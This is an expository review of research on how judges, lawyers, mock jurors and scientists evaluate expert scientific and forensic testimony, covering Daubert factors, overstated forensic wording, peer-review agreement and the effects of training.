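The judges' decisions were correlated with how valid they thought the study was, but those perceptions poorly reflected its actual design. Their decisions were also correlated with their opinions of how well jurors can evaluate science and how well cross-examination and opposing experts expose flaws. A judge may therefore admit a doubtful study, believing that someone else will catch its flaws.

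### What judges make of the *Daubert* factors

A judge could miss a confound and still apply the Supreme Court's suggested factors competently. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges to find out how well they understood those factors. Austin gives the main results:

| *Daubert* factor | Judges who understood it |
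|---|---|
| General acceptance | 81% |
| Peer review | 71% |
| Falsifiability | 6% |
| Error rate | 4% |

The judges understood the two factors that concern what other scientists have done with a piece of research, but few understood the two that concern the research itself, falsifiability and error rate. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. An error rate is how often a technique gives a wrong answer, and using it properly means asking which kinds of wrong answer occur. Suppose a lie detector wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people and misses 30 percent of liars. Tested on equal numbers of each, it is 80 percent accurate, but that figure doesn't tell a judge how far to trust the detector when it flags a witness as lying.

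People can sometimes use an idea they can't explain, so the 4 and 6 percent figures don't show that nearly all judges would be unable to evaluate a bad study. But the figures make it unlikely that many judges would apply these concepts without help. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes that earlier research found that judges used error rates less often than the other factors in their analyses.

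Of the judges surveyed, 91 percent thought gatekeeping was an appropriate role for them, but only 52 percent thought their education had prepared them for it. They also disagreed about what the Supreme Court intended in *Daubert*. About 32 percent thought the Court meant to raise the bar for expert testimony, 23 percent thought it meant to lower it, and 36 percent thought it only wanted to give judges a set of criteria.

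Reports from real trials show the same pattern. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys of federal trial judges from 1991 and 1998. Judges described their most recent civil trial with expert testimony, including whether they had limited or excluded any of it. Austin reports that 75 percent of judges had admitted the testimony in 1991 and 59 percent in 1998. By their own account, judges became stricter after *Daubert*.

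But judges can be strict about experts in general without being sensitive to bad methods. The judges in 1998 who had limited or excluded testimony mostly gave traditional legal reasons (they could tick more than one): it was irrelevant (47 percent), the expert was unqualified (42 percent), or it would not help the jury (40 percent). They cited problems of validity about 18 percent of the time, and falsifiability or error rates in fewer than 2 percent of cases. The questionnaire listed 15 reasons, including an unfalsifiable theory and an error rate that was unknown or too high, so these judges did not have to think of a flaw for themselves as the Florida judges did.

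One possible reason judges seldom rely on methodological grounds is that many experts don't present the kind of study that has a control group or a confound. Krafka and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 900 civil jury trials in California in which more than half of the experts were physicians and only 3 percent were scientists. When a doctor testifies about a broken hip, qualifications and relevance may be the right things to check. The surveys therefore don't show how often judges overlook methodological flaws.

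Court opinions also give mixed evidence on how much *Daubert* changed. Austin describes an analysis of 693 criminal appeals from 1988 to 1998 that found similar admission rates before and after the ruling. A second analysis, of federal trial courts' opinions in civil cases from 1980 to 1999, found that the standard had become tougher. Both could be true if judges became stricter mainly in civil cases. Neither analysis compared the rulings with an independent assessment of the science, so a higher exclusion rate might mean judges were catching more bad studies or were turning away more experts regardless of the quality of their science.

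### Lawyers who object every time

Lawyers could make up for some of this by telling the judge what is wrong with a study. In an experiment published in 2002, Kovera, Melissa Russano and McAuliff tested whether they would, giving employment lawyers from across the United States the same materials the Florida judges had received. The lawyers imagined that they represented the side the testimony was offered against and said whether they would file a motion to exclude, a formal request that the judge keep the testimony out.

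Austin reports that 95 percent of the lawyers said they would move to exclude the expert testimony, whatever the quality of the study. Most explained that they routinely try to exclude expert testimony that hurts their case. This is a sensible way to represent a client, since a motion may succeed and the lawyer loses little if it fails. The 95 percent figure therefore does not show whether lawyers can recognize a flaw.

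For a judge, a motion that lawyers file every time is useless as a warning. Imagine 100 studies, of which 40 are flawed:

| | Motions against the 40 flawed studies | Motions against the 60 sound studies | Share of motions aimed at a flawed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers object to 95% of all studies | 38 | 57 | 40% |
| Lawyers object to 95% of flawed and 30% of sound studies | 38 | 18 | 68% |

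In the first row, a judge who receives a motion should still think the study 40 percent likely to be flawed. In the second, the judge should think it 68 percent likely. Lawyers catch the same 38 flawed studies in both rows, but in the second row they do not challenge most of the sound studies, so a motion is evidence of a flaw.

A routine motion could still help if it named the flaw, because the judge could then check the point, but few motions would have done so. Of the lawyers who would object, only 5 percent gave the study's validity as a reason, and only half of those identified the actual flaw.

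The same lawyers described how they would cross-examine the expert. According to Kovera's account for the Association for Psychological Science, they rarely mentioned internal validity, and they questioned the validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. The second result matters more, because if lawyers had raised validity mostly against flawed studies, even rare questions would have given jurors more reason to doubt those studies than the sound one.

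The lawyers rated research as better science when the scientific community generally accepted it, regardless of its design. General acceptance is one of the *Daubert* factors and often a reasonable guide for someone who can't evaluate a study themselves. But it is unreliable when an accepted line of research includes a badly designed study, which is when a judge most needs the lawyer to examine the methods.

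### A different expert, and a much higher admission rate

The harassment case was an unusual test because judges were so reluctant to hear the testimony in the first place. Nearly two decades later, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera ran an experiment with testimony that judges were much more willing to hear. Their 2019 article built on Chorn's dissertation, which she wrote as Jacqueline Austin. The article's first experiment combined the 95 lawyers from the dissertation with 111 judges.

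The expert was a psychologist who had tested a litigant's intelligence. Participants read one of three accounts of the testing:

- The test was highly reliable, meaning that it gave consistent scores, and the psychologist had no expectation about the result.
- The test was highly reliable, but the psychologist expected a particular result.
- The psychologist had no expectation, but the test was less reliable.

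The flaw in the second version is experimenter bias, or nonblind testing.

The judges admitted both kinds of flawed testimony "at high rates", according to a passage that Palo Alto University quotes from the article. Neither flaw changed their decisions or their ratings of scientific quality. This result is harder to dismiss than the one from Florida because the admission rate was high enough for a flaw to lower it substantially.

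The experiment is still not very precise, because its 111 judges were divided among three versions, leaving about 37 for each. If 80 percent of judges would admit the sound test, an experiment of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a flaw's effect only if the flaw cut admissions to about 50 percent. It would usually miss a drop from 80 to 70 percent. Admitting the less reliable test can also be defended. Austin described its reliability as moderate, and a judge could reasonably find that this meets the legal standard and leave the test's weaknesses to the jury. That defense works less well for the ratings, because judges could have used them to mark a weakness too small to justify exclusion.

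Lawyers did slightly better than judges. They rated the less reliable test lower. With only about 32 lawyers per version, the difference had to be roughly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, and the contrast with the judges could easily be due to chance.

Austin found that lawyers gave lower ratings to testing with low reliability but did not write cross-examination questions to expose it. Some did write questions about the psychologist's expectations, although nonblind testing had not lowered their ratings. Perhaps reliability figures are easy to compare on a scale but hard to turn into a question, while lawyers often ask witnesses questions like "You knew what result to expect, didn't you?" A lawyer can ask this to suggest bias without having concluded that the test result is less sound. Neither ratings nor questions alone fully show what a lawyer has noticed. The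 lawyers' decisions about whether to seek exclusion of the evidence did not depend on the quality of the testing.

Judges excluded most of the harassment testimony and admitted most of the intelligence testing. The most plausible reason is the kind of evidence, although the experiments differed in too many ways to say for certain. The social psychologist offered general research about men, which a judge might think reveals little about one workplace. The other psychologist had examined the person in the case and used a familiar sort of test. Austin says that judges are disinclined to admit psychological testimony regardless of its validity, but the later experiment suggests that this reluctance doesn't extend to all such testimony.

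If judges decide mainly by the type of evidence, the harm from missing flaws depends on how often they admit that type. Suppose they see 100 sound and 100 flawed studies of a type they admit 17 percent of the time. They would admit 17 flawed studies and exclude 83 sound ones. With a type they admit 80 percent of the time, they would admit 80 flawed studies and exclude 20 sound ones. Cross-examination and opposing experts might help jurors evaluate the flawed studies that are admitted, but they can't make up for the exclusion of sound ones.

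### Scientists miss flaws too

Margaret Kovera's laboratory reports that when the 2002 project asked scientists to testify as experts against a colleague's flawed study, they identified what was wrong with it. They knew research methods and had, in effect, been told to look for problems. The lawyers had a similar motive but lacked the training. However, anyone preparing to attack a study has reason to criticize it even if it is sound, and the lawyers did criticize sound research. To show that experts can distinguish flawed studies from sound ones, a researcher would also need to count the flaws they allege in sound studies.

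Without that assignment, scientists can be swayed by features unrelated to a study's design. In *Scientists' Evaluations of Research* (1993), Timothy Wilson, Bella DePaulo and colleagues gave brief descriptions of flawed studies to research psychologists and to faculty at a major medical school. Each study came in two versions that differed only in the importance of the topic, such as heart disease versus heartburn. When the topic was important, both groups were significantly more likely to overlook the flaws and more willing to recommend publication.

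A follow-up article, *Biases in research evaluation*, considers three explanations. Scientists may assume that research on an important topic is probably good, using importance as a mental shortcut much like an expert's credentials. They may not notice the flaws. Or they may notice them but worry more about missing a real discovery than about publishing a false one.

The third explanation would make the leniency partly defensible. A journal might accept a weak study of heart disease because other scientists can follow it up, and because ignoring a real treatment would do serious harm. A court has less reason to be lenient, since it usually has to decide a case without waiting for better research, and a missing control group leaves the cause just as uncertain however important the subject is. Important subjects are also common in court. If jurors or judges share this tendency, they may be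 most forgiving of bad studies in cases about cancer or child abuse, but the 1993 experiment tested only scientists.

The largest body of evidence on scientists comes from peer review, in which researchers check a paper before a journal publishes it. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that reviewers often miss major errors. Consistent with this, about 18 percent of statistical results in psychology journals were incorrectly reported, even though checking many of them takes only arithmetic. Reviewers may not see checking the arithmetic as their job, so these mistakes are better evidence of how carefully reviewers check than of whether they could recognize a confound.

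Reviewers also disagree with one another. Across 45 studies, the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Agreement was no higher in the natural sciences than in the social sciences or humanities, and it had not improved since the 1970s.

A correlation that low means that the verdict on a paper depends heavily on who happens to review it. Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer's ratings correlate at *r* with another's, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of *k* reviewers:

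*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.34 between individual reviewers' ratings, the average ratings of two-person panels would correlate at about 0.51. Panels would need eight reviewers to reach 0.80, a common standard for a consistent measure, and journals rarely use that many. Consistent ratings could still be wrong, since all eight reviewers could miss the same confound. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because one reviewer may know the statistics and another the subject.

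Scientists who review papers also rely on reputation, as some jurors and lawyers do when judging experts, although scientists have less excuse for it. At a computing conference, reviewers who could see the authors' names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors and top universities than reviewers who could not.

Publication in a peer-reviewed journal had no effect on the Florida judges' decisions or on jurors' ratings of the suggestibility study. Although publication is one of the *Daubert* factors, it is only modest evidence that a study's design is sound, so a judge who gives it little weight may not be far wrong. It matters more that the judges and jurors in these experiments often had no better way to evaluate the study.

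### What does training add?

In their Florida experiment, Kovera and McAuliff recorded which judges had scientific training, and the results provide some evidence that it helps. Trained judges rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did and the study with a confound lower. This suggests that they were more sensitive to the flaw rather than more skeptical in general.

Training made no difference to ratings of the study with no control group or the one with possible experimenter bias. Oddly, it helped with a confound, which jurors seemed to find difficult, but not with a missing control group, which they found easier. Because there were several versions of the study and only some judges were trained, each comparison involved few people, and the exact pattern may be partly due to chance. Judges were also not randomly assigned to training, so those who took science courses may already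 have been more interested in research or better at abstract reasoning.

Austin describes 1988 research on graduate students that points to the same conclusion. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett examined whether students learn to apply statistical and methodological rules to everyday events and scientific studies. Psychology students improved during graduate school, but law students did not. So people can learn this kind of reasoning, but legal education at the time did not teach it. Psychology students get years of practice, though, so their progress is weak evidence of what a judge would gain from a short course.

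Judges are usually trained in short courses. Garrett, Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Judges and Forensic Science Education*, surveyed 164 judges from 39 states who had attended programs at the National Judicial College. Judges with more training reported excluding more forensic evidence. They may have been excluding weak evidence in particular, or they may have been skeptical of all forensic evidence. Judges who already had doubts may also have chosen to take more courses. The researchers described the effectiveness of such training as unknown. Measuring it would require randomly assigning judges to a course and then giving them both sound and flawed studies to evaluate.

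Aczel and colleagues found little evidence that training scientists to review papers is effective either, and telling reviewers what a journal expected improved their reviews only slightly. Judges may have more to learn than experienced researchers, so training could still help them more. But these results suggest that a few hours of instruction won't make someone reliable at detecting flaws.

Daniel Faigman, a law professor who specializes in scientific evidence, calls better-trained judges a "deeply unlikely" solution. Faigman (2025) notes in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* that only 6.6 percent of applicants to American law schools in 2023 had majored in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. When the *Daubert* case went back to the federal appeals court in California, the court described its own judges as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

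Faigman proposes that independent scientists review experts' reports for the court, much as they review papers for journals. A judge would still make the decision but would no longer have to find the flaws alone. Reviewers often disagree, so a judge who receives two reviews might face a new conflict between experts, though neither reviewer would be working for a client. The proposal is stronger if reviewers explain specific problems instead of giving a report an overall grade, because a judge who would never have noticed a confound may be able to follow a clear explanation of one.

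Faigman cofounded a company, JuriLytics, that sold such reviews to lawyers and judges. A Mississippi trial court appointed it as a technical adviser in one case, and it supplied two independent reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards and another two on causation and damages. The state's supreme court later mentioned the service favorably, but the company closed in 2020. Many lawyers wanted feedback that supported their position, not an account of the science that might contradict it. Several judges told Faigman that they were reluctant to hire a for-profit company but would probably welcome the same service from a nonprofit.

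## Does the pattern hold for forensic and clinical evidence?

Mock jurors seem to be better at judging some forensic and clinical testimony than they were at judging the social psychology studies in the classic experiments. They rate an expert who cites research higher than one who relies on intuition, and they rate evidence lower when someone tells them outright that its method is weak. But they often miss overstated conclusions, and few experiments have tested whether they can find a design flaw in this kind of evidence.

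Forensic examiners compare traces from a crime scene, such as fingerprints, bite marks or bullets, with samples from a suspect or a suspect's gun. They usually testify about a comparison they made, not an experiment they ran, so a missing control group cannot be one of the flaws. How much to trust them depends largely on whether anyone has tested how often examiners using their method get the right answer. Clinical experts, such as psychologists who assess how dangerous a person is, may also rely on interviews and professional judgment instead of a study.

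A juror listening to a bite-mark examiner might have to do any of these things:

- tell research from intuition, by noticing whether the examiner cites tests of the method or only her years on the job;
- notice overstated wording, such as a claim that the method never makes mistakes;
- find a design flaw, for example by realizing that a study of examiners' accuracy means little if they already knew whom the police suspected.

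Researchers often treat these tasks as a single skill, though someone could manage one and fail at the others. For example, *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* (Denne, Stolzenberg and Neal, 2021) cites the 2009 harassment experiment as evidence that jurors are poor at telling weak science from strong. That experiment tested only whether jurors could find design flaws, while the 2021 study tested whether they could tell research from intuition.

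### Research, a syndrome or a hunch

The case in their two experiments concerned a girl who accused a man of sexual abuse and later took the accusation back. The expert testified about how abused children behave and why a child who recants may still have told the truth the first time. In every version the expert covered the same topics, but the source of the claims changed:

- The research-based expert described a 2007 study in which about 20 percent of children took back an allegation.
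- A second expert relied on Child Sexual Abuse Accommodation Syndrome, a five-stage account of how children disclose abuse that Roland Summit drew from clinical work. Courts disagree about whether to admit it.
- A third expert kept a mental list of warning signs and then went with "my intuition".

In the first experiment, 270 people each read three cases, one with each kind of testimony. In the second, 966 people each read one case. Figures before the slash are from the first experiment, and figures after it are from the second. Both rating scales run from 1 to 7.

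| Basis of the testimony | Strength of the evidence | Scientific credibility | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 4.80 / 4.99 | 5.16 / 5.36 | 69.5% / 65% |
| Syndrome | 4.08 / 4.15 | 4.28 / 4.22 | 64.9% / 63% |
| Intuition | 3.01 / 3.59 | 3.27 / 3.79 | 55.8% / 57% |

The ratings put the three kinds of testimony in the same order in both experiments, and all the differences were statistically significant. (In their discussion, Denne and colleagues call the ratings for the syndrome and for intuition "indistinguishable" in the second experiment, but their results show a significant difference on both scales.) The second experiment is more convincing because participants in the first read all three kinds of testimony, which let them make a comparison that real jurors rarely can and perhaps guess what the researchers were testing.

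Verdicts only partly matched the ratings. Research-based testimony produced more convictions than intuition-based testimony in both experiments, but not significantly more than syndrome-based testimony in either. Syndrome-based testimony produced more convictions than intuition-based testimony only in the first experiment. Denne and colleagues conclude that jurors can recognize weak evidence but do not consistently use that judgment when reaching a verdict.

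That may be too harsh. The experts told jurors much the same thing about recantation, and later research has supported many of Summit's claims. Participants already believed, on average, that about 30 percent of children recant, so they could reasonably have accepted the point from either expert. The second experiment also does not rule out a real difference in verdicts. With roughly 320 people per group, the true conviction rate after research-based testimony could plausibly be from 5 percentage points lower to 9 points higher than after testimony about the syndrome.

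The ratings are good evidence that people value research over intuition, but the task was fairly easy. An expert who admits to following his intuition practically tells the jury what is wrong with his testimony. Participants also read a short cross-examination that attacked the source of the expert's claims. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the second experiment's original sample, mostly for failing comprehension checks or having taken part in a similar study. Above all, no version of the testimony cited a badly designed study. If the 2007 research had lacked a proper comparison group, participants might have rated it just as highly.

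### When everything about the expert is worse

Other experiments have found larger effects by making the weaker expert worse in many ways at once. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* (Younan and Martire, 2021) asked people to choose between death and life in prison for a convicted murderer, based partly on a psychologist's prediction that he would be violent again. The better psychologist had 14 years of relevant experience, had interviewed the man for 15 hours, used a validated risk assessment, and had scored 90 to 94 percent on accuracy tests. The worse one had two years of experience in private practice, had interviewed him for 30 minutes, relied on unvalidated judgment, and had never been tested for accuracy.

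In the first of two experiments, with 218 people, participants found the better testimony more persuasive. When the psychologist was likeable, it averaged 84.5 on a 100-point scale, compared with 62.7 for the weaker testimony. When the psychologist was arrogant and unfriendly, the averages were 72.8 and 47.9. The psychologist's manner, though irrelevant, changed ratings by 12 to 15 points, which was less than the 22 to 25 points for the quality of the testimony.

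Younan and Martire found no significant effect of quality on sentencing in this experiment, but their test effectively compared good and bad testimony only among people who had read the likeable psychologist's testimony. When all participants are included, 44 of the 112 who read the better testimony chose a death sentence (39 percent), compared with 26 of the 106 who read the worse testimony (25 percent). If quality had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur only about one time in 50. This comparison was made after the fact and needs repeating, but it makes the experiment poor evidence that quality doesn't affect decisions.

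*Limited not lazy* (Martire, Growns and colleagues, 2020) combined seven studies of expert evidence, most of it forensic, with 746 participants. On average, participants rated the persuasiveness of high-quality evidence at 80.3 out of 100 and low-quality evidence at 48.5. Even people who strongly believed that vaccines are harmful, that global warming is a hoax or that the earth is flat rated the better evidence higher, at 82 compared with 56.

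This is the strongest evidence that laypeople can judge expert testimony, but the 32-point gap comes partly from comparing different kinds of evidence. Of the 746 participants, 276 read the same poor report on shoe prints, with no better version for comparison. In most of the other studies, the weaker evidence came with plain warnings. In one study, participants learned that the technique was invalid, that the expert had the wrong qualifications and that other experts disagreed. In two others, they learned that a judge had excluded the testimony. Participants deserve credit for using these warnings, but few had to find the weakness themselves.

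### Experience against testing

People do less well when the weakness is a single fact competing with a more familiar sign of quality. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016) varied whether anyone had scientifically tested a forensic method, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the technology was. As Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* describes, they began online with 700-word summaries of two trials, a sexual assault with a bite mark and an attempted murder with a fingerprint. They then turned the fingerprint case into a video trial, based on a transcript of about 7,500 words, which community members watched before deliberating in groups.

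| What varied | Online summaries | Video trial |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific testing of the method | Evidence seemed stronger, but judgments of guilt did not change | No effect |
| Examiner's experience | Evidence seemed stronger, and judgments of guilt changed too | Evidence seemed stronger, but verdicts did not change |
| Sophistication of the technology | No effect | No effect |

Martin and Moore (2018) report the video trial's verdict result in *Study of Juror Judgments*, a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency that funded the work.

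The examiner's experience influenced jurors more consistently. Koehler and colleagues argue that jurors used it as a substitute for judging the evidence, and that the link between an examiner's experience and accuracy "has no basis in reality". An examiner who seldom learns which of her conclusions were wrong can work on thousands of cases without improving. In half the versions, jurors knew that scientists had tested the method. Relying on experience might have been reasonable if they had known nothing else about it.

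The size of the contrast is harder to interpret because the researchers varied training, number of cases and courtroom appearances together to make an examiner seem very experienced or very inexperienced. A smaller difference in experience might have had no more influence than testing did. But this doesn't explain why testing mattered online and then stopped mattering.

People may notice a statement about testing in 700 words but miss it in a trial ten times as long. This seems more likely than Koehler and colleagues' suggestion that people already consider fingerprint analysis reliable in the right hands, because the online participants presumably shared that belief and still responded to testing in the fingerprint case. However, the two experiments also differed in their participants and in whether people deliberated. If length is the reason, short written experiments overstate how well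 jurors would do in court.

Prior beliefs did seem to matter when the examiner admitted that the analysis could be wrong. Martin and Moore report that this admission lowered the value of bite-mark evidence but raised the perceived credibility of fingerprint analysis. *Communicating Forensic Science*, Schweitzer's (2015) own report on the project, describes jurors as apparently insensitive to evidence that a technique produces errors. The opposite reactions suggest instead that jurors noticed the admission, but may have taken it as a reason for doubt when they already distrusted the method and as a sign of honesty when they trusted it.

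*The Message or the Messenger*, a more recent set of experiments published in December 2025, also found that people rely on how an expert comes across. Mock jurors read testimony from eleven witnesses in a murder case and then from a DNA expert. His degree and hands-on work raised their opinion of his expertise, but whether they found his explanation satisfying mattered most consistently. It is sensible to want a satisfying explanation from an expert, but this offers little protection against a bad method, because someone can explain a bad method clearly.

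### Overstated wording

Forensic experts have often claimed more than their methods support. *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that found invalid forensic testimony in 60 percent of 137 trials that ended in wrongful convictions. In 2016 the US Justice Department told its laboratories to stop examiners from testifying to a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", according to the National Institute of Justice. Two years later the department issued wider guidelines on what its experts may say, which rule out wording such as "error free" and "perfect" (Clarke, *One Solution to Jurors Giving Too Much Weight to Improper Forensic Testimony*).

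Cassidy Koolmees and her colleagues tested whether jurors notice when an expert breaks these guidelines. Participants listened to a full mock trial in which the forensic expert committed zero to five violations. Samantha Springer of CSAFE, a forensic statistics center, reported the results from a conference talk. The number of violations did not significantly affect how confident participants were in their verdicts, how credible they found the expert, or how strong, useful and clear they found the evidence. Only their ratings of the evidence's quality differed, and apparently only between testimony with no violations and testimony with four or five.

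Springer's account is unclear about verdicts. She writes that only quality ratings differed significantly, but in the next sentence she describes a change in guilty verdicts at four and five violations. She also gives no percentages or group sizes, so we can't rule out that the experiment missed a moderate reaction to one or two violations.

The same research group reported a consistent result in a journal article, *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023). Mock jurors rated low-quality and high-quality forensic testimony alike unless they had first watched a short educational video. The video's effect suggests that people who knew what to look for could notice the flaws.

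Some ratings may also be too crude to capture doubts about wording. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) found that people rated bullet-comparison testimony highly for reliability, credibility and scientific quality in every version of their experiment. When nearly everyone chooses the top few points on a scale, a better version has little room to score higher, and small differences disappear.

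Jurors do respond to wording when it changes the conclusion enough. Stetson University (2025) describes experiments in which mock jurors decided whether a defendant had fired a gun in a public place. In one, 47.3 percent voted guilty when the firearms examiner reported an "identification", and 32.7 percent did when he said only that he could not exclude the gun. But jurors who heard that the evidence was "consistent with" the gun voted guilty at the same rate as those who heard "identification".

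"Consistent with" should have made jurors more cautious than "match", since a bullet may be consistent with many guns, but they apparently took the two phrases to mean the same thing. Courts and prosecutors may therefore change little by asking experts to use milder language, and CSAFE draws a similar conclusion from another study of firearms testimony. Convictions did fall when experts said "cannot exclude", which is encouraging, but this shows that jurors understood a weak conclusion, which is easier than noticing that a strong one goes too far.

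### Evidence on its own and inside a case

People who can judge a piece of evidence on its own may judge it differently once they know the rest of the case. In *Understanding Juror Perceptions of Forensic Evidence*, Smith, Bull and Holliday (2011) found that mock jurors correctly distinguished between strengths of evidence when they saw it without case information. When DNA evidence was part of a criminal case, they thought it stronger, particularly if it was weak or ambiguous, so the gap between weak and strong evidence narrowed. Smith (2011) also reports in her doctoral thesis, *The role of pre-trial attitudes about forensic science evidence*, that participants disagreed widely about how much weak evidence was worth.

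One explanation is that jurors fit evidence into a story about what happened, and a doubtful DNA match seems more solid when it completes a convincing story. But some of the change could be reasonable. Suppose a partial DNA profile from a crime scene matches the defendant and would also match 1 in 100 unrelated people. Assuming that the true source would certainly match, the match multiplies the odds that he left the DNA by 100:

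| Odds before the match | After a 1-in-100 match | After a 1-in-1,000,000 match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 (little other evidence) | 1 to 10, or 9% | 1,000 to 1, or 99.9% |
| 1 to 1 (strong other evidence) | 100 to 1, or 99% | 1,000,000 to 1, or nearly 100% |

Strictly speaking, the DNA evidence is equally strong in both rows. The likelihood that the defendant left the DNA differs, and the other evidence changes this likelihood far more when the match is weak. If participants answered a question about strength as though it were about that likelihood, they would have produced the pattern Smith and colleagues found without misjudging anything.

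Jurors would make a mistake if they then counted the other evidence again. A juror who considers the DNA strong because a witness saw the defendant nearby, and then adds the witness's account to the DNA, has used the same testimony twice. This could happen with any flawed evidence that supports the side a juror already finds more convincing. The risk of double counting is also a reason to be cautious about the recantation experiments, because Denne and colleagues gave participants almost no evidence apart from the girl's account and the expert's testimony.

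### Flaws that nobody points out

These experiments provide little evidence about the kind of flaw that jurors missed in the classic studies, because most of the weak testimony included a statement of its weakness. In the child abuse trial, nobody told jurors that the confound made the study ambiguous.

The shoe-print report in the collection by Martire and colleagues did contain a hidden mistake, a misinterpretation of the match known as the prosecutor's fallacy. It also disclosed that the expert was only 45 to 55 percent accurate in tests. Everyone read the flawed version, so the ratings can't show whether anyone spotted the fallacy, but older research suggests that many people would not. LaBat and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which participants heard that, if the defendant were innocent, there was a 2 percent chance his hair would match the culprit's. Some concluded that he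 was 98 percent likely to be guilty.

To see why this is wrong, suppose that the culprit and 1,000 innocent people could all have left the hair, and that there is no other evidence against any of them. About 20 of the innocent people would match, along with the culprit. A matching defendant would be one of 21 people and have less than a 5 percent chance of being the source. Jurors who make this mistake themselves are unlikely to notice when an expert makes it.

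The nearest forensic equivalent of experimenter bias is an examiner who knows details of the case that could influence a comparison. *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019) examines how jurors react when a lawyer raises this problem, not whether they notice it unprompted. For clinical evidence, the closest comparison is the intelligence-test experiment, in which the psychologist's expectations did not affect judges' ratings or rulings. The flaw was no easier to act on with a familiar clinical test than it had been in the harassment study.

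## Why do people see the fact but miss the flaw?

In the child abuse experiment, nine out of ten people who read about the nonblind interviewer could report that she knew what the study was supposed to find. But they did not rate the study significantly lower than other people rated the sound version. For the fact to affect a juror's rating and then the verdict, the juror has to:

1. know a rule that connects the fact to a possible error, such as "an interviewer who knows the prediction may influence the answers";
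2. think of that rule while considering the testimony;
3. trust the study less because of it; and
4. apply that doubt when deciding the case.

Psychologists have proposed explanations for failures at each step. The evidence is best for the first two: many people don't know the rule, and those who do often don't think of it unless something prompts them to look for problems.

### Missing knowledge

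A juror may never have learned why it matters that an interviewer knows the study's hypothesis. If so, teaching the rule should help, provided people can learn an abstract rule and apply it to new cases. Plato thought they could, and believed that arithmetic made even dull people quicker at other things, as Nisbett recalls in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* Twentieth-century psychologists rejected the idea, but on what *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) calls "rather scant evidence".

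In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett published four experiments on the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples give more dependable averages than small ones. Suppose 30 percent of children would answer a question wrong. If a researcher asks ten children, there is about a 15 percent chance that at least half will get it wrong. With 200 children, this would almost never happen.

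Fong and his colleagues found that people with several years of statistical training were much better at applying this rule to an everyday problem than people with less training. The people with more training had chosen to study statistics, so they may already have been better at such problems. But another of their experiments showed that training helped even when the researchers tested people completely outside the setting where they had learned the rule. This suggests that a lesson about drug trials could help a juror evaluate a study of children's memory.

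Knowing the law of large numbers would not have helped anyone find the flaws in that memory study, because it already had 200 children. Lehman and colleagues tested a more relevant skill, reasoning about confounded variables. They also tested statistical reasoning and the logic of "if" statements. They compared graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and in medicine had large effects, but law students did not get better at statistical or methodological reasoning.

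Two results from the courtroom experiments also fit this explanation. The Florida judges with scientific training rated the confounded harassment study lower than untrained judges did, and mock jurors could distinguish good forensic testimony from bad only after watching an educational video.

However, people also fail to use rules they know. Scientists who review papers for journals often miss major errors, but scientists who were asked to testify against a colleague's study found its flaws, perhaps because they had a reason to look. The laypeople who read a definition of preregistration and passed a test on it had no more confidence in preregistered studies than in others, though the definition may not have told them why preregistration matters.

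Training may also improve people's explanations more than their judgments. Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, found that instruction in the law of large numbers led people to reason more analytically about everyday problems, but eliminated bias only in their written justifications. Mock jurors mostly give ratings and verdicts, so training that improves their written reasons might do less for their decisions.

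If jurors miss the flaw mainly because they lack knowledge, explaining why interviewers should be blind to the prediction should lower their ratings of the nonblind study and leave their ratings of the sound one unchanged. The results from scientists suggest that jurors would also need practice recognizing when the rule applies, or a reminder to check.

### Shortcuts

Two theories of persuasion describe what people do when they can't or won't evaluate an argument closely. Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model, and Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model. For present purposes they work in much the same way:

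1. People want to hold correct opinions, but they vary in how much effort they put into forming them.
2. Close scrutiny requires both ability and motivation. Ability depends on things like prior knowledge, distraction and how complex the message is. Motivation depends on whether the issue affects the person, how responsible they feel for the decision, and their need for cognition.
3. People who have both ability and motivation examine the arguments, and good arguments persuade them more than bad ones.
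4. People who lack either one rely more on heuristic cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments.

Chaiken called the careful approach "systematic" and the easier one "heuristic". Petty and Cacioppo called them "central" and "peripheral". People can use both at once, and a cue may then strengthen or weaken the effect of the arguments.

Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman demonstrated the role of motivation in a 1981 experiment. They presented participants with a proposal to make college seniors take comprehensive exams, telling some that the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education had prepared it and others that a high school class had. The source strongly influenced participants' opinions when the issue had little personal relevance. When the issue was highly relevant, the source made no difference, and good arguments persuaded them.

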